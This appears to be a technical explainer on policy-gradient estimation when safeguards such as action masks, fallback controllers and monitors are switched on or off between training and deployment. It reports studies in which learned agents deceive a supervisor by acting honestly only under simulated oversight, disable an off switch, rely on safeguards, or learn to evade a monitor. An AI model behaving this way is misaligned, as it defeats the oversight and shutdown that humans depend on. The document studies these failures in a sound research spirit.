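# Policy gradients when the sampling policy differs from the deployed policy: safeguards switched on or off between training and use

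## Background: policy gradients, importance ratios and safeguards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by adjusting the system's action probabilities directly, and engineers use them for robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, large language models. The basic formula is valid only if the system that gathers the experience is the one the developers want to improve.

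Safeguards can break that condition. When a supervisor takes over from a learning car, or a filter stops a robot's dangerous command before it reaches the motors, the recorded experience comes from the learner and the safeguard together. If the car is then sold without the supervisor, the system in use differs from the one that generated the training data. A policy can also be trained in simulation without a filter and then used with one. In both cases, the usual gradient estimate may improve the wrong system. The size of the error depends on the estimator and on how far the safeguard shifts the probabilities.

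### The policy gradient and its sampling assumption

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A trajectory τ is a complete run of states and actions, and its return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards discounted. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the same average when the first action is a. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average behavior in that state. These averages depend on who acts from then on, so a state at the edge of a cliff has a higher value when a supervisor is there to step in.

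Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, p_θ(τ) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, and J(θ) for the expected return. The gradient of J then follows in three lines, which Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive for any distribution with adjustable parameters:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla J(\theta) &= \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)\\
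&= \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the rule that the derivative of log p is p's derivative divided by p. The third holds because p_θ(τ) is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, and only the policy's depend on θ. Statisticians call ∇log π the score. Ronald Williams published the resulting method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It runs the policy, multiplies each trajectory's score by its return, and averages the results.

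The second line weights each trajectory by p_θ(τ). Averaging over samples applies this weighting without computing the factor, because more likely trajectories appear more often, but this works only if π drew the samples ("on-policy" sampling). If a different sampling policy μ drew them, the average weights each trajectory by its probability under μ, and the result is no longer the gradient of J, as Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*.

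### Bias, variance and baselines

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true quantity, and an unbiased estimator has zero bias. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one repetition to the next. Mohamed and colleagues note that an unbiased gradient lets an optimiser's convergence guarantees apply, while low variance permits larger and therefore fewer steps.

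REINFORCE has high variance, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s) from the return. Suppose one action earns 100 and another earns 101. Without a baseline, each update raises the sampled action's probability with a weight of about 100, and the difference of 1 becomes clear only after averaging over many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the weights are −0.5 and +0.5. The usual baseline is V(s), which turns the return into an estimate of the advantage (*Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey).

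Subtracting a baseline adds no bias as long as b(s) does not depend on the action and π does the sampling:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0
$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and so is the average score when actions are sampled from π. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) shows that when actions are sampled from μ instead, the average score equals −∇KL(μ‖π), where the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of π lie from those of μ. If every action earns a reward of 1, no policy is better than any other and the true gradient is zero, but the uncorrected estimate still moves π towards μ. If every action earns a reward of −1, the estimate moves π away from μ.

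The choice of baseline, which is harmless on-policy, therefore affects which policy off-policy training produces. Cao and colleagues analyse a method that deliberately lowers the baseline by a constant. They show that this is equivalent to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the sampled data, which keeps it close to behaviour the data cover. If a guarded system produced the data, the added term trains the policy to imitate that system.

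### The importance ratio for one action

There is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. For a single action and any function f,

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)]=\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,f(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\rho(a)\,f(a)\big],\qquad \rho(a)=\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}
$$

The factor ρ is the importance ratio, which is the probability of the sampled action under the target policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. If μ takes an action half as often as π would, each sample of that action gets a weight of two. When f(a) is the reward times the score, samples from μ give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for π, at least in a one-step problem. The target here is π without a safeguard, but it can also be π with one, in which case the ratio and the score must both use the combined system's action probabilities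 in place of π's.

The identity holds only if μ can produce every action that π can, or at least every one that contributes to the average. Reweighting cannot restore an action that never occurs in the data. The set of actions that a distribution can produce is called its support, and an example from Mohamed and colleagues shows that a related support problem can give the score-function estimate the wrong sign. Let x be uniform between 0 and θ, and let the objective be the average of x, which is θ/2. The true gradient is +1/2, but the score-function estimate averages −1/2, because raising θ makes values just above the old θ possible and no sample lies there.

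Even with full support, the importance ratio adds variance, because an action that is rare under μ and common under π is sampled rarely but gets a large weight. The main families of estimator are clipped-ratio objectives (such as PPO), truncated importance sampling, V-trace and Retrace. They all use this ratio but differ in how they keep it from growing too large.

### Kinds of safeguard

From here on, a safeguard is any component that changes what a policy does or samples. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish the policy that the algorithm trains from the distribution of actions that reach the environment. We call the first the bare policy and the second the guarded policy. A hard safeguard gives some actions probability exactly zero, whereas a soft safeguard makes some actions less likely but leaves every action possible.

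Masking with renormalisation is hard. The safeguard strikes out the forbidden actions and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one:

$$
\pi_{\text{guarded}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\ \text{ if } a \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}
$$

Here Z(s), the pass rate, is the total probability that the bare policy gives to allowed actions. If the mask allows no actions in some state, the formula is undefined. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses a default policy in such states.

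Replacing forbidden actions with a fallback is also a hard safeguard, provided the check catches every forbidden action. The safeguard checks each action the bare policy proposes and replaces a forbidden one with a safe action, such as a random allowed action or the output of a backup controller. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) contrasts this with projection, a variant for continuous actions such as steering angles, which picks the allowed action nearest to the proposal. Projection moves the probability of forbidden actions to the boundary of the allowed region, and a fixed backup controller moves it to the backup action.

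With substitution, the training log can also record either the action the policy proposed or the one the environment received. Krasowski and colleagues observe that logging the proposed action keeps the update consistent with the current policy. Logging the executed action matches the reward to the action that earned it, but the update then uses an action that did not come from π. Masking discrete actions removes this choice because the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

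A protective prompt, which tells a language model to avoid some behaviour, is soft, meaning that it can make an answer very rare but can't rule it out, because the model gives every token a positive probability. (Decoding settings can undo this. Top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens before each draw, can make a very rare answer impossible.) Activation steering, which changes the numbers passed between a network's layers, is soft for the same reason. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes such an intervention as a function inserted ahead of the remaining layers, with the weights unchanged. Prompting and steering are also related in training. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says that one steering technique can count as a variant of inoculation prompting, which alters the prompts used during training.

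A monitor can read each finished rollout (in language-model training, one sampled response or run) and discard the suspicious ones before the update. This is in effect a mask over whole trajectories, hard if the monitor catches every run of a given kind and soft if it misses some. Discarding runs changes the training data but not the model's behaviour during the run. A monitor that only subtracts reward changes the objective instead, and also leaves the sampling alone. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies such penalties and warns that training against a monitor could teach a model to evade it.

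### A three-action example

The following sections reuse a small example with one state and three actions, of which only C is dangerous.

| System | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| With a hard mask on C | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| With a soft safeguard on C | 0.62375 | 0.37425 | 0.002 |

The pass rate is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and dividing 0.5 and 0.3 by 0.8 gives the second row. The third row describes a leaky filter that lets through one in a hundred attempts at C. When it blocks an attempt, it draws again from A and B in their usual proportions. It would be hard to tell the leaky filter from the mask by watching a few hundred actions.

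Under substitution, the guarded policy would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0 if the fallback were always A, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0 if it were chosen at random between A and B. The example uses only the mask and the leaky filter.

### Safeguard removed, safeguard added

The deployed policy is the distribution that selects actions in use, and its return is the one that matters. In the guard-removed case, the safeguard is on while trajectories are sampled and off at deployment. Langlois and Everitt describe a supervisor who overrides an autonomous car during training to stop it driving off the road, but nobody overrides it afterwards. In the three-action example, the actions would appear in the training data in the proportions 0.625, 0.375 and 0, but the deployed system would pick the third action, C, one time in five.

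In the guard-added case, the policy gathers training data without the safeguard, which is switched on only at deployment. Shperberg and colleagues mention this as one of the two usual ways to apply a shield, their word for a mask on unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues mark a method by Osbert Bastani (2021) as "deployment only" in their survey. It checks and replaces actions using model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead with a model of the system, and Bastani tested it on a simulated bicycle and a pole balanced on a cart. The method is an exception in the survey, which concerns methods that guarantee safety in both training and operation. With such methods, the safeguard is neither added nor removed between training and deployment.

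### Two smaller mismatches with the same mathematics

Most recent work on importance ratios for language models deals with staleness and engine mismatch rather than safeguards. Staleness arises when an earlier version of the policy generated the trajectories. Engine mismatch arises because one program generates text quickly and another computes gradients, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) writes a token's importance ratio as the product of a staleness factor and an engine-mismatch factor. A safeguard would contribute a third factor, and the identity for one action applies to all three in the same way.

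A safeguard can create a much larger gap than an engine mismatch does. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average engine gap per token was small and that the worst tokens differed by about 1.0 in log-probability, a factor of roughly 2.7. The leaky filter in the example changes the probability of C by a factor of 100, or 4.6 in log-probability, and the hard mask makes the gap infinite.

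Even a small mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can harm training. The same study trained a larger Qwen model with an ordinary text-generation engine and again with one that matched the trainer exactly. Reward on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the ordinary engine, but reached 0.534 with the matching one. A stale sampler can do more harm because a biased update widens the gap between it and the trainer, which biases the next update further. In 40-step runs on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues measured 46.5% accuracy with on-policy sampling. The uncorrected policy gradient reached 26.4% when the sampler ran at reduced numerical precision, and 0.2% when the sampler kept its initial weights throughout.

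Engineers can shrink both of these gaps by copying fresh weights to the sampler more often or by making the two programs compute identically. Neither fix removes the gap a safeguard creates, because the safeguard is meant to change the probabilities. The evidence that corrections work for language models therefore comes mostly from ratios fairly close to one, and it is weak evidence that they would work for an action whose probability a filter has cut a hundredfold.

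## Which system does the gradient improve?

Whether a gradient estimate is biased depends on which objective's gradient it is meant to estimate. A safeguard creates two possible objectives: J_bare(θ), the expected return when the policy acts alone, and J_guard(θ), the expected return when the safeguard is applied to the policy's choices. Both depend on the same parameters θ, but their gradients can point in different directions.

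The three-action example shows how much they can differ. Suppose A earns 0, B earns 1, and C earns −1 if it reaches the environment. The policy stores one adjustable number per action, its logit l, and makes π(a) proportional to exp(l_a), which is the softmax rule. The table gives the exact gradient of the return with respect to each logit for the bare policy, the hard mask on C, and a fallback that executes B whenever the policy proposes C.

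| System | Expected return | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Gradient on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.27 | −0.22 |
| Policy with a mask on C | 0.375 | −0.234 | +0.234 | 0 |
| Policy with C replaced by B | 0.50 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Each row is the correct gradient for its own system. The bare policy's gradient discourages C, the mask's leaves C's logit unchanged, and the fallback's encourages the policy to propose C. Ordinary REINFORCE on data gathered without a safeguard follows the bare policy's gradient, even if developers plan to switch on a fallback later. When the safeguard is on during sampling, the result depends on which action the log records and which probability the update differentiates.

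The formulas below cover one decision. In longer tasks they apply at each state, with the reward replaced by Q_guard(s,a), the average return after taking action a in state s with the safeguard still on.

### Scoring the proposed action

Let the policy propose a, and let the safeguard turn it into an executed action e with probability g(e|s,a). The learner can treat g as part of the environment, much as it would treat a slipping gear in a robot's arm. Like the environment's probabilities, the safeguard's then do not depend on θ, so the derivation of REINFORCE goes through unchanged:

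$$
\nabla J_{\text{guard}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad a_t=\text{the proposed action}
$$

So this estimate is unbiased for the guarded system. The log must include every proposal, even those the safeguard overrode, but the update doesn't require the actions the safeguard executed instead.

The argument requires g to stay fixed as θ changes. A frozen classifier with a fixed backup controller satisfies this. A mask that redraws from the policy until it gets an allowed action does not, because the redraws also depend on θ. Summing the scores of all the draws, including the rejected ones, makes the estimate unbiased again. If the code scores only the first draw, each state's contribution is multiplied by Z(s), the probability that a draw from the policy is allowed in that state. Each contribution still points in the right direction, but the states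 where the safeguard intervenes most get too little weight.

### Scoring the executed action

The learner can also treat the safeguard as part of the policy. Under a mask, an allowed action has probability π(a|s)/Z(s), so its score is

$$
\nabla\log\pi_{\text{guarded}}(a\mid s)=\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)-\nabla\log Z(s)
$$

The executed actions come from this distribution, so multiplying this score by the return gives an ordinary on-policy estimate. It is unbiased for J_guard, like the estimate that scores proposals.

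Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy when the mask overwrites forbidden logits with a huge negative number such as −10⁸, which is how programmers usually build masks. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Their worked example has four equally likely actions that all earn a reward of 1, with the third forbidden. If the policy draws the first action, the update to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without the mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with it.

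A forbidden action's logit gets no direct update in states where the mask forbids it, so training never teaches the policy that the action is forbidden there. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) compared a masked agent's internal features in states where a given action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. The features stayed highly correlated throughout training, at roughly 0.8 to 1.0, and returns collapsed when they removed the mask. This is consistent with Huang and Ontañón's proof, which covers only the masked policy.

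With a fallback, the executed action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the proposals that lead to it. In the example, B reaches the environment with probability π(B) + π(C). Scoring the logarithm of that sum is also unbiased for J_guard and gives the same +0.10 on C's logit as scoring the proposals.

### Naive masking

A common shortcut is to sample from the masked policy but compute the update with the bare policy's probabilities, which Huang and Ontañón call naive invalid action masking. A language-model pipeline does the same thing if it samples with some tokens blocked and then recomputes log-probabilities over the full vocabulary. Because the bare score equals the masked score plus ∇log Z, the average update with a baseline b(s) is

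$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{guarded}}}\big[(Q_{\text{guard}}-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]
=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{guarded}}}\big[Q_{\text{guard}}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{guarded}}\big]+\big(V_{\text{guard}}-b\big)\,\nabla\log Z
$$

The first term on the right is the correct contribution to the gradient of J_guard. The second term is zero when the baseline is the exact guarded value V_guard(s). Otherwise, it raises the pass rate if the baseline is too low and lowers it if the baseline is too high. In the example, the correct update to C's logit under the mask is 0. Naive masking gives −0.075 with no baseline, 0 with a baseline of 0.375, and +0.125 with a baseline of 1, so too high a baseline makes the policy more likely to choose an action it has never carried out.

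In a one-step problem where all forbidden actions earn the same reward, the shortcut gives exactly ∇J_bare/Z, the bare policy's gradient scaled by 1/Z, if the baseline is set to that reward. This works because the missing samples would have had zero weight. But the developer has to know the reward in advance, since masked data never contain it.

Substituting a fallback breaks the shortcut even with the exact guarded value as baseline. Whenever B runs, naive scoring credits B, although in two of every five such cases the policy had proposed C. With the exact baseline of 0.5, the update to A, B and C is (−0.25, +0.25, 0), while the correct one is (−0.25, +0.15, +0.10). Writing f for the fallback and c for the action it replaced, each replaced sample adds an error of

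$$
\big(Q_{\text{guard}}(s,f)-b(s)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(f\mid s)-\nabla\log\pi(c\mid s)\big)
$$

A baseline equal to the fallback's value would remove the error, but a learned value function estimates the average value over all actions. Krasowski and colleagues advise recording the executed action only when training with off-policy methods, which do not require the action to come from the current policy.

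Huang and Ontañón compared the two ways of masking in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. They trained agents with PPO to harvest resources on maps of four sizes. The mask covered the choice of which unit to command and which to attack. Both numbers in the table are averages over four random seeds.

| Map | Share of training needed to solve the task: correct / naive | Final return: correct / naive |
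|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 8.7% / 11.7% | 40 / 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 11.1% / 14.0% | 40 / 40 |
| 16×16 | 11.5% / 30.6% | 40 / 40 |
| 24×24 | 18.4% / 49.1% | 40 / 38.5 |

Naive masking did better on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources. It slowed down sharply as the maps grew, and the KL divergence between successive policies was far higher than with the correct update. The ∇log Z term is a likely cause. On the largest map the agent picks a unit from 576 locations, usually only two of them valid, so an untrained policy has a pass rate of about 0.003. Almost all of its probability is on forbidden choices, and an update that changes the pass rate can move a lot of that probability at once. PPO's learned baseline is also inaccurate early in training, when the pass rate is lowest.

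A protective prompt raises the same issue, even though it forbids no actions. The model samples its answer with the prompt in context, and the trainer can compute the answer's log-probability with or without the prompt. Keeping the prompt gives an unbiased gradient for the prompted model. If the trainer drops it, the gradient differs in a way that no simple pass-rate formula describes. An exact baseline doesn't generally correct this difference, because the prompt's effect varies from token to token.

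### How a policy comes to rely on a safeguard

In the fallback example, the policy proposes C one time in five. Each time, the environment receives B instead and the log records a reward of 1, so the learner gives C the same credit as B. Since the average return is 0.5, the gradient on C's logit is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.10, and training reinforces the forbidden proposal.

The effect can last a long time. If the logits follow the exact gradient in very small steps, C's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.28, when the guarded return is about 0.85. C's probability then falls because B's logit grows faster than C's, but it is still 0.17 when the guarded return reaches 0.99. A developer who watched only the guarded return would see a nearly perfect system, even though it would take the dangerous action about one time in six with the fallback switched off.

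The logging is correct, the update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J_guard, and a policy that relies partly on the safeguard does maximise J_guard. Naive scoring with an exact baseline would leave C's logit unchanged on average. It is the wrong estimator for the guarded system, but it therefore does less harm if the safeguard is later switched off.

Whether reliance develops depends on how good the fallback is. In general, the gradient on a forbidden action c's logit is

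$$
\pi(c\mid s)\,\big(Q_{\text{guard}}(s,f)-V_{\text{guard}}(s)\big)
$$

A fallback that earns more than the policy's average return, such as a skilled supervisor who takes the wheel and steers well, reinforces the proposals that trigger it, and one that earns less discourages them. For example, if the safeguard replaced C with A, which earns 0, the average return would be 0.3 and the gradient on C would be −0.06. A policy could therefore learn to avoid danger when an emergency stop ends the task with no reward, but learn to rely on rescue when the rescue goes smoothly.

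A penalty for triggering the safeguard can reverse the sign of the gradient on C's logit. If each intervention subtracts h from the reward, the gradient becomes 0.10 − 0.16h, which is negative when h exceeds 0.625. This threshold is the fallback's reward (1) minus the average reward of the policy's allowed proposals (0.375), so it changes as the policy learns. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmarks, penalizing the agent each time the safety check intervened also improved performance with the safeguard on.

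### Which learning objectives take the safeguard into account

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked a similar question about learners whose actions a human operator sometimes overrides with a fixed alternative policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition, under which an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under interruption would become optimal in the long run without further interruptions. In other words, Orseau and Armstrong wanted training with the safeguard on to maximise J_bare.

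They showed that Q-learning meets this standard if it explores enough. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by adding the reward to the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, attributes this result to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that what it learns does not depend on which policy gathered the data. It describes on-policy methods, including policy gradients, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

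Langlois and Everitt showed that the on-policy/off-policy distinction is not enough to determine which system the gradient improves. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a function P_A(a|π,s), the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the policy is π. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe masks, human overrides, and a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activations before letting it proceed.

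They then asked what common learning objectives lead to in such a process. Three of them estimate action values from

$$
Q(s,a)=\mathcal R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]
$$

where γ discounts later rewards. They differ only in how they choose the next action a′:

- Q-learning takes the a′ with the highest value. Langlois and Everitt prove that its solution is the optimal policy for the process without the safeguard.
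- "Virtual" Sarsa draws a′ from the bare policy. It is on-policy, yet it has the same solution as Q-learning and also ignores the safeguard.
- "Empirical" Sarsa uses the a′ that the environment received. Its values correctly predict future interventions, but it chooses the current action as if nothing would modify it. In some processes it has no solution at all.

A fourth objective is to maximise the observed return directly, as evolution strategies do by trying many policies and keeping the better ones. The optimal policy is then the one that earns the highest return with the safeguard on, even if it does so by getting round the safeguard.

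Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small environments. In the first, the agent can enter a simulation or the real task, and in either it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and aborts if the policy exploits the flaw there. Honest completion gives a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, exploiting the flaw adds 1 in either place, and an abort subtracts 3. In the second environment, a supervisor may halt the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the third, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, but most of its actions are then random.

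| Algorithm | Simulated oversight | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters reality, tries to cheat, gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Enters reality, tries to cheat, gets caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Cheats in reality, acts honestly in simulation | Yes | No |

In the first environment, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by learning to deceive the supervisor. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but they cheated openly. No algorithm handled both the off switch and the whisky well, since an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores the harm the whisky does.

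The proof for Q-learning does not cover a permanent hard mask, because it assumes that every action reaches the environment infinitely often in every state, and the mask always blocks the forbidden actions. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, by contrast, still let the learner try every action occasionally.

The derivations above show that when the safeguard depends only on the state and the proposed action, scoring either the proposals or the guarded distribution follows the gradient of J_guard. In this case, policy gradients adapt to the safeguard, as evolution strategies do. The simulated-oversight supervisor is different because its decision depends on what the policy would do in another state. Scoring only the proposed actions leaves out the effect of θ on the supervisor, which is the part of the gradient that rewards looking honest in simulation. This omission biases the estimate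 for J_guard, but a developer worried about deception would welcome the bias.

Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE in only one further test and left its analysis to future work. The test has three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, and a safeguard that favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE ended with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.49 and 0.00, for an expected reward of −0.54. Evolution strategies reached +0.55, and the three value-based methods reached −0.46. The REINFORCE policy is not optimal with or without the safeguard, since always choosing the first action would be best without it, and putting all the probability on the second action would have raised the expected reward to 0 with it.

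### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Robotics researchers face the same choice with continuous actions, where a common safeguard projects each unsafe command to the nearest safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of training with this projection. A developer can treat it as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or make it the policy's last layer and differentiate through it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way.

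For policies that choose actions at random, the two approaches often coincide. The density of the projected action generally has no simple formula, but Sebastien Gros and colleagues showed in 2020 that the proposed action's score still gives an unbiased gradient for the projected policy. If the algorithm also estimates advantages from rewards and state values alone, both approaches make identical updates. The proof covers basic actor-critic methods, which train a value function (the critic) alongside the policy, but it does not extend to PPO.

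Both approaches suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and therefore the same return. Suppose the largest safe steering command is 1, the return equals the executed command, and the policy draws proposals from a normal distribution. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 both give a return of 1. The gradient with respect to the distribution's mean is the probability that a proposal falls below 1. This is always positive, so training keeps raising the mean, even past the limit. When the mean is two standard deviations above the limit, the gradient is only 0.023, but it still points the wrong way for a system that will later run without the projection.

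Aliasing causes a different problem for deterministic policies, which learn by following the critic's slope. If the projection is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic is flat in the directions that the projection removes, so the gradient does not move an unsafe proposal back towards the safe set. If the projection is treated as part of the policy, the projection's derivative is zero in those directions. In a simplified quadrotor example, Markgraf and colleagues made 50 updates with the projection in the environment, after which the policy's action was still outside the safe set and its projection was not the best safe action.

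Markgraf and colleagues ran their main experiments on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management, with seven training runs per method. With the stochastic algorithm A2C, treating the projection as part of the environment and differentiating through it gave the same returns, as the theory predicts. With the deterministic algorithm TD3, treating the projection as part of the environment did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where differentiating through it did slightly better. Several TD3 runs that differentiated through the projection failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic's imperfections. A learned critic is rarely completely flat, so it still provides some useful slope in the blocked directions, where the projection's derivative is exactly zero.

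Penalising the distance between the proposed and executed actions helped in most cases. For A2C, it improved returns substantially on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly on energy management. It made navigation slightly worse because the best routes pass close to obstacles, so a penalty for approaching the limit conflicts with the task. For TD3, adding the distance directly to the policy's loss improved the differentiated version on all four tasks, as did training a second critic to predict future penalties. On each task, at least one of these methods matched or beat the environment approach with penalties, though differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The returns measure how well the policy and projection work together, which is what matters when the projection stays on in use. They are weaker evidence about the bare policy, although a distance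 penalty does push it towards proposing safe actions itself.

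## What happened when safeguards were removed or added after training

To measure how much a policy relies on a safeguard, an experimenter has to test the same policy with the safeguard on and off. Many ablations instead compare policies trained separately with and without it. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared controllers trained with a safety override and its penalty to controllers trained without them. The aim was longer gaps between control updates, and on a pendulum the average gap was 0.385 seconds with the override and 0.266 seconds without it. This comparison doesn't show how either policy would behave if an operator switched the override on or off after training.

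Even in a crossed test, the policy must be compared with one trained without the safeguard to show whether training with it made the policy worse. If success falls when the safeguard is removed, the fall measures only how much the safeguard was contributing. A policy trained without it might have done just as badly.

### Backup controllers for docking spacecraft

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents for a crossed test, with ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. Run time assurance is a controller that checks each command and overrides unsafe ones. The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. A docking craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres away and succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. On the way, it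 must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer.

Half of the agents learned with PPO, an on-policy method. The others learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and rewards varied behaviour. Each algorithm ran in up to five configurations:

- no controller during training
- no controller, with a penalty for breaking the safety limits
- controller on, with no penalty
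- controller on, with a penalty for each intervention
- controller on, with the executed command in the log in place of the proposed one

Of the four kinds of controller, two switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre and two make the smallest change that keeps the craft safe. Within each pair, one uses safe limits worked out beforehand and the other simulates the backup manoeuvre before each decision. The table gives the share of PPO episodes that ended in a successful docking, first with the controller on and then off. Each figure covers ten agents and 1,000 episodes.

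| Controller | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backup, precomputed limits | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 60% → 55% | 94% → 93% |
| Fixed backup, simulated | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 50% → 44% | 89% → 92% |
| Smallest change, precomputed limits | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 68% → 54% | 89% → 89% |
| Smallest change, simulated | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 3% → 0% | 3% → 0% |

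Hamilton and colleagues use the second row as their main example of reliance. In 2D, switching off the simulated backup cut the unpenalised agents' success from 92% to 34%, and the penalised agents' from 73% to 46%. In 3D, the penalised agents' success did not fall. The size of the drop varied widely with the controller. In the other rows, the unpenalised agents' success in 2D fell by between 2 and 77 percentage points.

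Docking rates also understate how much the agents relied on their controller. The unpenalised 2D agents in the top row still docked 83% of the time without it, but they broke the speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. The penalised agents broke it about once in 700 steps.

In the 2D experiment with the simulated backup, training with the controller did not appear to make the bare policy worse. Without the controller, agents that had trained with it but without a penalty docked 34% of the time, compared with 27% for agents that had trained with neither. The first group had not learned to dock safely on their own, and the controller had hidden this failure. Agents that trained without a controller but were penalised for speeding docked 93% of the time without one, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that this configuration was the most effective overall.

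The penalties differed greatly in size, which makes that conclusion less certain. The penalty for breaking the speed limit was at least 0.1 per step, while the penalty for an intervention was 0.001. The penalised 2D agents still triggered the simulated backup about 108 times per episode. Their total penalty for this was about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful docking, so they had little incentive to stop relying on the backup.

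The same controller may have given agents a stronger reason to learn to slow down by themselves in 3D. Test returns include a deduction for speeding. With the controller on, the unpenalised agents averaged +2.0 in 2D but −33 in 3D. Only frequent speeding can produce a figure that low, so the 3D controller evidently didn't prevent all speeding. The paper's description of the rewards leaves unclear whether the deduction also applied to the penalised agents during training. If it did, they had to learn to slow down without relying on the controller.

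### Why the random seed matters

Hamilton and colleagues cite the large standard deviations in the affected groups as evidence that chance determines whether an agent comes to rely on the controller. For success rates, the standard deviation can't show this, because each episode scores 0 or 1, and any set of such scores with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). For p = 0.34 that is 0.47, whether every agent docks about a third of the time or about a third of the agents always dock and the rest never do.

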